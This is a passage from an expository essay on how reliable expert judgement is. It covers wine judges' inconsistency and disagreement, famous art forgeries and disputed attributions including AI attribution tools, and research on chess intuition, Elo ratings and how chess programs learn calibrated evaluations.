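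Adding judges is better than having one judge taste again. Averaging one judge's scores from four tastings of a wine reduces his noise but not the effect of his personal taste. On the rough split above, shared opinion would make up about 54% of the variation in his average, compared with 67% in the average of four separate judges.

If individual judges' scores correlated at 0.34 and each competition averaged four judges' scores, the results of different competitions would correlate at about 0.67. The actual average correlation among the 13 competitions was 0.11, which implies a correlation of only about 0.03 between individual judges.

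Several things could explain the gap. Medals are cruder than scores. Wineries tend to enter their better wines, and wines of similar quality are harder to rank. Judges on the same panel also taste from the same bottle on the same day, often in the same order, and some of them talk to each other. Their agreement partly reflects these conditions, which a panel at another competition doesn't share. The Spearman-Brown formula counts all agreement as signal, so it overstates how reliable panels are if some of the agreement comes from these conditions. The same problem arose with Cutting's students.

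Some scoring rules also make judges appear to agree more than they do. According to De Nicolò and Dubois, the International Organisation of Vine and Wine's protocol discards any score more than seven points from the panel's average. This protects a wine from one careless judge, but it also removes evidence that the panel disagreed.

### The Judgment of Paris

The most famous blind tasting took place in Paris in 1976, when Steven Spurrier, an English wine merchant, and his American associate Patricia Gallagher asked nine French experts to compare French and Californian wines. Californian wines came first among both the reds and the whites. Malkiel (2024), in *Tastings at Tea Time*, recounts that one expert dismissed a celebrated French wine as "definitely California". Another judge, the magazine editor Odette Kahn, demanded her score sheet back.

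The scores from the tasting support a weaker conclusion than the one people usually remember, that California beat France. For the white wines, Bodington calculated a Kendall's *W* of 0.43, on a scale of agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (every judge ranks the wines identically). That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.37 between pairs of judges' rankings, close to Ashton's average for wine judges in general.

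Even that may overstate the judges' independent agreement, because they discussed the wines while scoring. Correlations between pairs of tasters ranged from -0.21 to 1.00, and two experts who score independently rarely reach 1.00.

The winning white was Chateau Montelena from California, with 130.5 points. Sources disagree on whether the runner-up, a French Meursault Charmes, had 126.5 or the same 130.5. Montelena's scores varied much more from judge to judge, which the totals don't show. Bodington therefore fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the judges' rankings. The model gives each wine a probability of being a judge's first choice. To predict second and later places, it removes the wine already chosen and repeats the process with the rest. The best-fitting estimates gave the Meursault a 27% chance of being a judge's first choice and Montelena 24%.

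Bodington concludes that the French wine, a Meursault, was the most likely winner. But under the same model, the Meursault has only a 53% chance of beating Montelena on any one judge's list (0.27 divided by 0.27 + 0.24), so it would be better to call it a tie. The judges were much clearer about the bottom of the list. David Bruce's wine scored only 42 points and has almost no chance of being anyone's favourite.

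Carayol and Jackson reanalysed the scores of the Californian and Bordeaux wines, using them to estimate each reviewer's bias and accuracy. Their ranking also differs from the original. When reasonable methods of combining the same scores give different rankings, the scores don't contain enough information to settle the ranking.

The economists Orley Ashenfelter and Richard Quandt held a similar event in Princeton in 2012, with New Jersey wines in place of California's. Malkiel reports that the nine tasters' rankings showed no statistically significant difference between the wines, although the French wines cost many times more. New Jersey's supporters took this as proof that its best wines could compete with Bordeaux. But a test with only nine inconsistent tasters could easily have missed a real difference.

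### Treating each rating as a random draw

The evidence so far suggests that a published score of 92 is closer to one draw from the range of scores the judge might have given than to a measurement. In *Context and cross-section data improve analyses of wine ratings*, Bodington (2024) tries to estimate that range when a judge has tasted the wine only once. His method first treats all possible scores as equally likely, then moves some of the probability towards the observed score. A refined version also uses other judges' scores, giving more weight to judges whose past scores help to predict this judge's.

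Bodington tested the method on data from a tasting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, where 15 judges scored wines on a scale from 50 to 100 and unknowingly tasted some of them three times. One judge gave the same Pinotage 70, 75 and 80. Bodington treated each set of three scores as showing the judge's true range, then checked how well he could estimate that range from just one of the scores. Taking the single score at face value produced an average squared error of 0.971. The basic method cut this to 0.006 and the refined one to 0.003.

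Most of that improvement comes from admitting uncertainty. A rough calculation from Bodington's figures suggests that a forecast treating all 51 possible scores as equally likely, regardless of the judge, would have had an error of about 0.01. Adding information from other judges reduces the error further, but by a smaller amount.

Bodington looked at 557 sets of three scores from the California State Fair in which the judge had given the wine at least one Gold. Across those sets, the standard deviation was 3.1 steps on the fair's scale of award categories. If a shopper knows only that a judge once gave a wine a Gold, a calibrated guess about that judge's next score for the wine has to cover much of the scale.

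### What can be said for the judges

Competition judges work long days, their palates tire, and each wine affects how the next one tastes. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, relays judges' reports that a dry, acidic wine can earn a high score because it is refreshing after several sweet or alcoholic ones. The wine can also change as it stands in the glass. Malkiel writes that his tasting group knows it is time to rank the wines when Quandt announces that "the wines are changing on me".

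Hodgson's results probably understate how consistent the same judges could be with only six wines and a quiet afternoon to taste them. They are still a fair test of medals, because judges award medals under competition conditions.

The subjectivity of wine is another defence, and it can excuse two judges who disagree, since one may like oak and the other may not. It is a weaker excuse for a judge who gives the same wine a Bronze and a Gold in one flight, unless his preferences changed between glasses.

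Average figures also hide large differences between judges and between kinds of wine. A study summarised by UC Davis found that two thirds of judges were significantly reliable with red wines but only half with whites, and "significantly" here means only better than chance. Bodington reports that most correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 California State Fair fell between 0.3 and 0.7, so many pairs agreed considerably more than Ashton's average. Experienced panels also agree with each other more than they agree with consumers, so they must have some standard in common, though other drinkers may not share it.

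### Do people enjoy expensive wine more?

In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (2008), Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues looked for that difference in 6,175 ratings from 17 tastings. The 506 volunteers tried 523 wines priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle and rated each one bad, okay, good or great. Neither the tasters nor the servers knew which wine was which. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

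Untrained tasters liked expensive wines slightly less. On a 100-point scale, they would score a wine that cost ten times as much 4 points lower, while trained tasters would score it 7 points higher. The difference between the groups was statistically significant. The evidence that trained tasters preferred expensive wine was weaker, significant only at the lenient 10% level. Both patterns became stronger when Goldstein and colleagues left out the cheapest 10% and the most expensive 10% of the wines.

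However, price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in enjoyment ratings. The rest came from differences between tasters, other qualities of the wines, and noise.

Trained tasters may have learned to notice qualities that are expensive to produce, or to like the wines critics praise, which become expensive because of the praise. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux, so price can't be an independent check on expert taste. They leave open whether training causes the difference between trained and untrained tasters or whether people with unusual palates are more likely to take wine courses.

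Carayol and Jackson found more reason to trust experts to predict wine prices. They estimated the quality of young Bordeaux wines by combining over 45,000 ratings, again allowing for each reviewer's bias and accuracy. These estimates predicted prices even after they controlled for prominent experts' ratings. Prices also responded more strongly to the ratings of experts they estimated to be more accurate. A merchant could use such estimates when deciding what to pay for a new vintage. But Goldstein and colleagues' figures give someone buying wine for untrained friends no reason to choose the more expensive bottle.

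## Can art experts tell an authentic work from a forgery?

Researchers can test wine judges only against themselves, one another and the market, because nobody can look up a wine's true score. A painting has a true author, so an expert who attributes it to Vermeer is either right or wrong. Attribution therefore looks like a better test of a trained eye. But the truth seldom comes out, because the artist is usually dead and a successful forger has every reason to keep quiet. When it does come out, someone had usually doubted the attribution beforehand.

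### How experts attribute a work

The oldest method is to judge the work by eye. A connoisseur who has seen hundreds of Greek statues forms an overall impression of a new one, then tries to explain it. The archaeologist John Boardman wrote in an essay in *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993) that "instinct without experience is useless". He thought it should be possible, though extremely difficult, to spell out the knowledge and visual parallels behind such a reaction.

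In the 1870s the Italian critic Giovanni Morelli, who had trained in medicine, tried to make attributing paintings by eye more systematic. He argued that composition and expression are poor guides to authorship because pupils and copyists imitate them. Artists draw earlobes and fingernails by habit, so Morelli compared those instead. His best-known success was a reclining Venus in Dresden, which the museum had listed as a copy after Titian. Morelli attributed it to Giorgione, and most scholars now accept that Giorgione at least began it.

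Morelli's method is worse at detecting forgeries than at detecting pupils' work. Suppose a certain shape of earlobe appears in 90% of an artist's genuine works and 5% of his contemporaries' works. Finding it multiplies the odds that the artist made the work by 18, which turns an even chance into about 95%. But a modern forger can read Morelli and copy the earlobe. If it also appears in 90% of forgeries, finding it doesn't change the odds that a work is genuine rather than forged.

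Experts also check a work's provenance, the record of who has owned it, and have its materials analysed. Both checks are better at exposing a forgery than at confirming an original. Los Angeles Times' *The Anatomy of a Controversy* quotes the Getty scientist Frank Preusser as saying, "You can't prove authenticity; you can prove a forgery." A pigment invented after a painter's death rules him out, but a careful forger can use an old canvas and period pigments.

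### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

In 1937 a lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family estate asked Abraham Bredius to look at a large painting of Christ with his disciples at Emmaus. Bredius was in his eighties, had directed the Mauritshuis museum in The Hague for twenty years and was a leading authority on Vermeer. According to the website Essential Vermeer, he soon announced the discovery in the *Burlington Magazine*, calling it "a wonderful moment in the life of a lover of art". The Museum Boijmans in Rotterdam bought the painting for 520,000 guilders before the Rijksmuseum could. CODART, a network of curators of Dutch and Flemish art, recounts that admirers compared it in importance to Rembrandt's *Night Watch*.

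Time's *Art*, a report from 1938, lists the evidence then given for the painting's authenticity. The jug, the girl in the background and the young man who had posed for the disciples all appeared in well-known later Vermeers. The lemon yellow, pearl grey and deep blue were typical of him. The composition resembled a Caravaggio that Vermeer could only have seen in Rome, which seemed to show that he had studied in Italy. A forger could have taken all of these features from other pictures. The resemblance to Caravaggio was also a departure from Vermeer's known work, and it should have raised doubts, but people took it as a discovery about his youth.

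CODART also quotes a dissenter who found the picture "just bad and crude" and thought it absurd to attribute it to Vermeer. That critic used quality as evidence of authorship and was right that Vermeer hadn't painted it, but the inference is risky because great painters sometimes paint badly.

A confession and later tests settled the case, not connoisseurs. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested the painter Han van Meegeren on suspicion of collaboration for selling a painting to Hermann Göring. ArtBabble explains that, to avoid punishment, he confessed that he had forged it. Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen's *The men at Emmaus* credits this confession with exposing the museum's picture too. Van Meegeren had a motive to confess even if he was lying, so investigators had him paint another fake Vermeer in custody, and chemists found a modern synthetic resin in the paint of the earlier ones.

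### What a forgery teaches the eye

Many people now find it hard to see how anyone took the Emmaus picture for a Vermeer. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman offered an explanation in *Languages of Art* (1968). Someone who can see no difference between an original and a forgery will still look at them differently once he knows that one is forged, because he then knows there may be a difference he could learn to see. That gives him a reason to look for it, and by looking he practices telling the two apart.

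In Goodman's account of the van Meegeren forgeries, experts decide whether a new picture is a Vermeer partly by comparing it with the pictures they already accept. Once they had accepted van Meegeren's Emmaus picture, his next forgery was easier to accept because it resembled a picture they already counted as a Vermeer. After he confessed and the forgeries were grouped separately, even amateurs could see what they had in common.

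The damage is worst when there are few genuine examples. Scholars universally accept only about 34 Vermeers, so one false addition makes up nearly 3% of what later experts learn from. Only one generally accepted biblical scene by Vermeer survives, and van Meegeren favoured biblical subjects. Artdaily's *Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen announces new findings on Van Meegeren's forgeries* lists two more of his forgeries owned by the Boijmans, *Head of Christ* and *Isaac Blessing Jacob*. An expert who took all three for Vermeers would have learned Vermeer's religious style mostly from van Meegeren's forgeries.

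Goodman thought a copy could be a better picture than the original. Rembrandt, for example, might copy a painting by his teacher Pieter Lastman and improve on it. So even a perfect record in attribution would not prove that an expert can tell better work from worse.

### The Getty kouros

A kouros is an ancient Greek statue of a standing nude youth. In 1983 a dealer in Basel offered one to the J. Paul Getty Museum in California. Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros* (2012) reports that more than thirty experts inspected it. The museum bought it in January 1985. It didn't disclose the price, but the Los Angeles Times says other reports put it at up to $12 million. Most of the scholars consulted thought the statue was probably genuine, and a scientific test seemed to confirm this.

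The test concerned the statue's surface. Scientists believed that magnesium had slowly leached out of the marble and left a crust of calcite, a process they thought nobody could fake. Then a laboratory reproduced the process, and further analysis showed that the crust was actually calcium oxalate, which can come from lichen growing naturally or from an acid wash. Boardman, who had found the statue's surface strange, admitted that scientific arguments he couldn't adequately judge had perhaps "overpersuaded" him.

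The evidence against the provenance was more decisive. One of the supporting letters was dated 1952 but had a postal code that did not exist until 1972. A forged letter doesn't prove the statue is a forgery, since a dealer might also invent a history for a looted original. In 1990 the scholar Jeffrey Spier found an undoubtedly fake torso that resembled the kouros. The Getty bought it for comparison and tried to prove that its own statue was fake too, but failed. The torso had marks from power tools and the kouros did not, and the two came from different blocks of marble.

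In May 1992 the museum sent the statue to a colloquium in Athens, which drew 130 specialists by The Art Newspaper's count. In the published papers, experts drew opposite conclusions from the same features.

| Feature | As evidence that the statue is ancient | As evidence that it is modern |
|---|---|---|
| Feet and base | The left foot bends according to an Archaic convention (Kleemann) | The sculptor virtually copied them from one known kouros (Trianti) |
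| Knees | Two genuine statues have similar ones (Ridgway) | They have no exact parallel (Harrison) |
| Proportions | They fall within the range of 25 other kouroi (Guralnick) | The chest and shoulders are the opposite of the Greek ideal (Harrison) |
| Mixture of early and late details | Excavated statues have similar mixtures (Ridgway) | It is a patchwork of several regional styles (Delivorrias) |
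| Carving | The sculptor used techniques that modern carvers do not (Rockwell) | The few surviving tool marks do not fit Archaic habits (Triantis) |

Brunilde Ridgway pointed out a flaw in her colleagues' reasoning. If a detail matched a genuine kouros, they assumed a forger had copied it, and if it matched nothing, they assumed a forger had made a mistake. A calibrated judge can't count both results as evidence of forgery. If finding a match makes forgery more likely, finding none must make it less likely. A judge who would raise the probability of forgery either way should have started with a higher one.

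Some of the experts who agreed on the verdict had opposite reactions to the statue, which would not show up in a count of votes. Jean Marcadé found it the most elegant of all known kouroi and especially appealing to modern taste, and he suspected that it was modern. Georgios Dontas said it left the viewer cold, and thought its defects meant it could not be genuine.

Helmut Kyrieleis had a "very unpleasant feeling" about the kouros but refused to give a verdict, because he had seen too few fakes. This is a good reason, since someone who has studied only genuine statues knows how varied they are, but not how closely a forger can imitate them. Boardman went through photographs of authentic kouroi and asked himself how he would react if each came on the market without documents. Several would have made him suspicious. The test wasn't blind, since he knew the statues were authentic, but it showed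 him that his unease was a poor reason to condemn a statue.

The disputed statue had already begun to affect scholarship. Evelyn Harrison complained that the art historian Andrew Stewart had used it to illustrate the aristocratic ideal that kouroi represented and had linked it to the city of Megara. If the statue is a fake, Stewart gave his readers a modern work as an example of ancient Greek sculpture.

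For years the Getty Museum labeled its kouros "Greece (?) about 530 B.C. or modern forgery". Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018) records that the museum moved the statue into storage that April. The museum's director, Timothy Potts, says "It's fake" in News Sniffer's *Five Must-See Artworks at the Renovated Getty Villa*. He may well be right, but nobody has identified a forger.

### The Knoedler forgeries

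The Knoedler Gallery in New York, in business since 1846, sold 32 fake paintings between 1994 and 2008 as works by Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and other Abstract Expressionists. All of them came from Glafira Rosales, a dealer on Long Island. *De Sole et al v. Knoedler Gallery, LLC et al* (Gardephe, 2015), a federal judge's ruling on two buyers' lawsuits, sets out the history. Rosales said that most of the paintings came from an anonymous collector, "Mr. X", who had bought them directly from the artists, in cash, and left no papers. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Art Dealer Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*, a painter working at home in Queens made them. Rosales sold more than 60 fakes through Knoedler and a second gallery. The galleries paid about $33.2 million for them, and their customers paid more than $80 million.

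In December 2004 Domenico and Eleanore De Sole bought a forged Rothko for $8.3 million from the Knoedler gallery, which had paid Rosales $950,000 for it. Before they paid, Knoedler's president, Ann Freedman, sent a letter naming eleven specialists who had "viewed" the painting. Eleanore De Sole thought this meant they had said it was real. According to Spencer (2016), *After the Knoedler Trial*, some experts later said they had seen only a transparency or had just glanced at a painting, and others said nobody had asked them to authenticate anything. Center for Art Law's *WYWH Knoedler Trial Uncut Week 2* (2016) calls the list a clever marketing tool. The list was very weak evidence of authenticity because it named people who had seen the painting and not objected, whereas eleven careful, independent verdicts would have been strong evidence.

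Other experts objected early. In 1994 and 1995 Richard Diebenkorn's family told Freedman that at least two of the "Diebenkorns" did not look authentic. In 2003 the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR) examined a "Pollock" that a buyer had bought on condition of a favourable review. Its specialists disagreed about the attribution, but even some who accepted the painting had the same concerns about its technique and style as those who rejected it, and gave them less weight. IFAR declined to support the attribution, and Knoedler refunded the buyer's $2 million. In 2007 Knoedler sold another of Rosales's "Pollocks" for $15.3 million.

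Late that year the foundation responsible for Robert Motherwell's catalogue told Freedman it thought seven "Motherwells" were forgeries. Knoedler hired a laboratory to test two of them, supposedly painted in 1953 and 1955, and the analyst found pigments that did not exist until ten years later. Rosales pleaded guilty in 2013. Freedman, who argued there was no evidence she had meant to deceive anyone, settled with the De Soles during the 2016 trial.

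The specialists who objected were right, but people remember their doubts because the paintings turned out to be fake. If these specialists had also doubted some genuine works, hardly anyone would know.

Forgers still get dates wrong. In April 2026 two people pleaded guilty over more than 200 counterfeit works (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Individuals Plead Guilty to Prolific Counterfeit Art Scheme*, 2026). Fortune's *Father daughter duo duped New York City art world* (2026) describes a fake Andrew Wyeth with a false Knoedler stamp on the back. The stamp was dated 1976 but included an address number that had gone out of use in 1962. Someone with no eye for art could check the address, as with the postal code and the pigments.

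### Why famous cases don't give an error rate

We can't infer connoisseurs' error rate from these cases, because they include only mistakes that came to light. Suppose an expert approves 100 works, of which 10 are forgeries. People become suspicious of 5 of the works, and investigators show that 4 of those are fakes. The public record then shows 4 mistakes in 100 approvals, when there were 10. Someone who looked only at the investigated works would find 4 mistakes in 5.

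Wrongful rejections are even harder to count. A rejected work loses most of its value and may go into storage, where people have little reason to examine it again. Kyrieleis cited the archaeologist Adolf Furtwängler, who thought it far worse to condemn an ancient work than to accept a good imitation. A curator who agrees might reasonably keep a statue on display even if it has only a 40% chance of being genuine. But she should still put the chance at 40%, because the harm of a wrongful rejection doesn't make the statue more likely to be genuine.

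One notorious mistake is also poor evidence about an expert's other verdicts. Dirk Hannema, the museum director who bought the Emmaus picture, wrongly attributed several other paintings to Vermeer. Almost nobody believed him when he insisted that a painting of a windmill was by van Gogh, but experts authenticated it about 25 years after he died.

A proper test would mix genuine works with forgeries, all of known origin, and ask experts for the probability that each is genuine. The organisers would need works the experts didn't already recognise, which is difficult with famous artists. They could also show some works twice, as Hodgson did with wine.

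### Fifty years of changing Rembrandts

Catalogues of Rembrandt's paintings are the nearest thing to a long record of expert verdicts. Bredius's 1935 catalogue listed 630 paintings, Horst Gerson's listed 420 in 1968, and Christian Tümpel's listed 265 in 1986. Tümpel therefore left out at least 365 of Bredius's 630 paintings, or 58%. If Tümpel was right, a painting picked at random from the 1935 catalogue had at most a 42% chance of being by Rembrandt.

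A group of Dutch art historians began the Rembrandt Research Project in 1968. They put paintings they accepted as Rembrandt's in category A, paintings they rejected in category C, and paintings they could neither accept nor reject in category B. This let them record some doubt, but they gave no probabilities, so nobody could check whether their verdicts were calibrated. The older members resigned in 1993, and Ernst van de Wetering took over and dropped the categories. In the final volume, published in 2014, he reattributed to Rembrandt about 70 paintings that the project or other scholars had rejected.

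One disputed painting is a small *Raising of the Cross* that belonged to Bredius. He catalogued it as a Rembrandt, the project rejected it, and the art historian Jeroen Giltaij has since attributed it to Rembrandt again. Tree-ring dating indicates that the wood came from a tree felled no earlier than 1642. People had thought it was a study for the larger *Raising of the Cross* that Rembrandt painted for the Prince of Orange in the 1630s, and the wood is too late for that. But Rembrandt lived until 1669, so the wood doesn't rule him out.

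These reversals show how often later experts disagreed with earlier ones, but the later verdict may be the wrong one. They are still a reason to be wary of certainty. An expert who is 95% sure of each attribution expects to be wrong about one in twenty, but later experts dropped well over half of Bredius's list within about fifty years.

### When machines disagree about a painting

Software that attributes paintings from images has an advantage over a connoisseur because its makers can test it on works it wasn't trained on. But they still depend on experts to say who painted the works in its training data.

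In 2023 two teams reached opposite conclusions about the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child. Researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham used facial recognition to compare it with Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. They reported a 97% similarity between the two Madonnas and concluded that Raphael had painted both. Later that year the Swiss company Art Recognition estimated an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint the tondo.

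The two percentages measure different things. The first measures the similarity between faces, so a good copy of the *Sistine Madonna* would also score highly. The second does estimate the probability that the painting is genuine, but it is useful only if the program is calibrated on paintings like this one. Accuracy on undisputed masterpieces can't establish that, because disputed paintings are harder to judge and less often genuine. Suppose a program learns from equal numbers of real and false Raphaels and gives a painting an 85% chance of being real. If only one in twenty of the paintings that owners submit is genuine, the correction applied earlier to conference acceptances cuts the 85% to about 23%.

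The argument over *Samson and Delilah*, which the National Gallery in London bought as a Rubens in 1980, has lasted longer. In 2021 Art Recognition put the probability that Rubens did not paint it at about 91%, but the gallery kept the attribution. In 2025 the artist and art historian Euphrosyne Doxiadis argued in the book *NG6461: The Fake Rubens* that the picture is a forgery. A program can't settle the dispute neutrally, because someone has to choose which paintings to train it on as genuine Rubenses. If they include *Samson and Delilah*, the program learns to accept pictures like it, much as experts who had accepted one van Meegeren found it easier to accept the next.

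A single probability that an artist painted a picture has no clear meaning when two people may have worked on it. An AI analysis of the *Madonna of the Rose* in the Prado concluded that Raphael painted most of it but that someone else painted Saint Joseph. Scholars had already considered that Raphael's assistant Giulio Romano might have worked on it.

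## What does chess show about trained intuition?

A chess player who trusts a speculative attack learns within hours whether it worked, and no critic's opinion can change the result, whereas an art expert may wait decades to learn whether an attribution was right and often never finds out. People can also identify strong chess players from their results without first agreeing on which moves are good, which avoids the circularity in Hume's account.

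The result of one game is still a poor test of any single judgement, because each player makes perhaps 40 moves and a bad one may go unpunished if the opponent misses the right reply. But a serious player plays thousands of games, and programs much stronger than any human can now check each move in seconds. So if experience can train anyone's intuition, it should train a chess player's.

### What masters see in five seconds

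In work first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, recount his finding that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, or even fewer, and looked roughly as far ahead. But masters quickly came up with the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. De Groot thought that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

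De Groot also showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters could replace 23 or 24 of 25 pieces. Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a strong club player ("Class A") and a beginner, using positions from real games. They later added nine positions from a puzzle book because the master had complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

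| Player | Middle-game pieces placed correctly (of 24–26) | Endgame pieces placed correctly (of 12–15) | Puzzle-book positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | about 8 | 81% |
| Class A | about 8 | about 7 | 49% |
| Beginner | about 4 | about 4 | 33% |

When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse on these boards than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master did not simply have a better memory. He recognised four of the nine puzzle-book positions, but he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those and 79% in the others, so he wasn't just remembering famous games either.

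Players rebuilt positions in quick bursts, with pauses of more than two seconds between them. Pieces within a burst were usually related in several ways, such as defending each other or standing side by side, while pieces separated by a pause were related much less often. Chase and Simon interpreted each burst as a "chunk", a familiar group of pieces that a player remembers as one item. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. The usual estimate is that a master has learned 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. That figure goes back to this research and is extrapolated from how much masters recall, since nobody can count the patterns directly.

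The study tested only one master, and its finding that stronger players had no advantage in remembering random positions was probably not quite right. Later researchers reviewed other experiments and found that stronger players remembered random positions slightly better. This is consistent with the theory, because a random board will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance.

A bigger problem is that the recall experiments measure memory, not judgement. Someone might remember where every piece stood and still have no idea what to play. Chase and Simon proposed that each familiar pattern brings a suitable move to mind, but the experiments don't test whether it does.

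Learning the patterns takes a lot of practice, but the amount varies widely. Chang and Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*, cite research in which one player became a master after 3,000 hours of practice and another needed 23,600. They also cite an analysis of several studies in which practice explained 34% of the reliable variation in chess skill. The remaining 66% may not all be talent, because players estimate their practice from memory and some use their hours better than others. Even so, someone's results are a much better guide to their skill than their hours of experience.

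### How much of the skill is calculation?

If chess masters mainly recognise good moves, they should play nearly as well when they have little time to calculate. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon tested this using simultaneous exhibitions by Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player. Kasparov played about half a dozen strong opponents at once, which left him little time for each move, yet his results were only slightly below his usual standard. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributed much more to his skill than looking ahead.

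Burns (2004) studied blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9, although players had less than 5% of the normal time. At that correlation, by the conversion used earlier for wine judges, blitz results and ratings would put two randomly chosen players in the same order about 86% of the time.

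This correlation reflects how players compare with one another, so it can stay high even if everyone's moves get worse. If blitz lowered every player's rating by 300 points, the correlation would be perfect, even though the lost thinking time had mattered a great deal. The correlation could also be high because the same people are good at both recognition and calculation. Gobet and Simon avoid the first problem by comparing Kasparov's play in exhibitions with his own normal level, but he is a single, exceptional player.

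van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, looked at how well differences in skill predict results as games get faster. They used games from an online chess server and from world championship matches. In both, skill differences became less predictive as time got shorter. Burns had also found that speed narrows the gap between players, but less so among strong players, as one would expect if they relied more on recognition. van Harreveld and colleagues concluded instead that slow thinking is at least as important to strong players as to weak ones.

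Their design has a weakness too. Fast games produce more accidents, such as hurried blunders and losses on time, which would make results less predictable even if ordinary play depended mostly on recognition.

In *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*, Chang and Lane (2016) disputed the assumption behind the blitz argument. They found that players make most moves very quickly and save considerable time for the important ones. Suppose a player makes 40 moves in five minutes. If 30 of them take three seconds each, the other ten can take 21 seconds each, enough to work through several replies. Chang and Lane argue that the same is probably true of simultaneous exhibitions. They also report that stronger players calculated more, and more accurately, than weaker ones, which conflicts with the usual reading of de Groot. His weaker players were still experts, so he may have compared people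 too similar in skill to reveal the difference.

This is good evidence that players still calculate in fast games, but it doesn't show how much of their skill comes from calculation, since they also have to recognise which moves deserve the time. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that players tend to think longer in positions where thinking helps more. At the 2026 Candidates Tournament, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura spent nearly 68 minutes on one move, according to Chess.com's *Science of Chess*. He may have recognised by intuition that the position needed that much thought, but intuition evidently wasn't enough to choose the move.

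None of these designs removes recognition or calculation while leaving the other intact. The most likely interpretation is that players find candidate moves by recognition and use calculation to reject those that only look good, but there is no reliable figure for how much each contributes.

### Elo ratings as calibrated forecasts

Chess ratings measure skill, and they also work as forecasts. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, give the Elo formula for the expected score of a player rated *R*₁ against one rated *R*₂:

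expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)/400))

A 200-point rating advantage in chess gives an expected score of about 0.76 per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A player can average 0.76 without winning 76% of games, for example by winning 60%, drawing 32% and losing 8%.

After each game, the system changes a player's rating by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* sets the size of the adjustment. If *K* is 20, the favourite in this example gains 4.8 points for a win, loses 5.2 for a draw and loses 15.2 for a defeat. If a player keeps scoring above their expected score, their rating rises until the expected score matches their results. Ratings therefore have a built-in correction for miscalibration, which few critics or reviewers have.

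The correction works only as well as the formula fits the games. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that the formula fits poorly on Lichess, a chess site with its own rating system. In Lichess blitz games between equally rated players, White scores 0.515 on average, while the formula gives 0.5. The effect of a rating gap also depends on the players' level and the speed of the game.

Ratings are also relative to a pool of opponents. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested a program that earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs there. And if everyone in a pool improves equally, nobody's rating rises. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think this happened after much stronger free chess software appeared in 2020. In 3.9 million tournament games, the draw rate rose from about 24% before the pandemic to 28% afterwards, while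 the distribution of ratings barely changed. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it. Ben-Moshe and Genesove can't confirm the cause because their data don't show who used the software.

Since the extra draws replaced both wins and losses, expected scores hardly changed. Forecasts based on the old figures would still have been well calibrated for average scores, but would have put the chance of a draw about four percentage points too low.

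### How a program learns to judge a position

A value network, the part of a chess program that evaluates positions, forecasts a game's result from the board, whereas an Elo forecast depends only on who is playing. The network learns through self-play, in which the program plays many games against itself and stores the positions. Each position is labelled with the game's final result, from the viewpoint of the player to move, and training adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to those results. The improved program then plays more games for the next round of training. *Playing Board Games with the Predict Results of Beam Search Algorithm* (2024) describes a simple version that minimises the average squared difference between prediction and result.

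That is the Brier score again, and it explains why the predictions tend towards calibration. Ignore draws, and suppose that the player to move wins 70 of every 100 games from positions of a certain kind. If the network predicts *v* for all of them, its average error is

0.7 × (1 − *v*)² + 0.3 × *v*²

The average squared error is smallest when *v* is 0.7, where it equals 0.21. A prediction of 1, meaning a certain win, would give 0.3. The program learns to predict 0.7 from the results of many similar positions, without anyone giving it that number or labelling the position "good". Those positions must come from many separate games, because 80 positions from one game all share one result.

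Many chess networks predict separate chances of a win, draw and loss. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) combines these into one number, the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. This loses information, because a dead draw and a wild position that either side is equally likely to win both come out at 0.5. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) also learns to predict the squared error of its own evaluation. An AI reviewer with a similar output could flag its least trustworthy scores.

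*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares ways of estimating who would have won games that the program cut short at a move limit. The crude method counts the pieces, with a queen worth 9, and divides the difference by 39, the total value of one side's pieces. A player who is a queen ahead gets 9/39, or about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is a certain win, which is far too cautious because that player usually wins. The other method uses the network to run a fresh search from the final position. Playing some games to the end showed which estimates were better. At an earlier stage of training, the search had a Brier score of 0.444 and the piece count 0.491, where lower is better. At a later stage, the scores were 0.193 and 0.388. Yet the search picked the right winner in over 98% of the games that someone won at both stages, so that percentage alone would have hidden most of the search's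 improvement.

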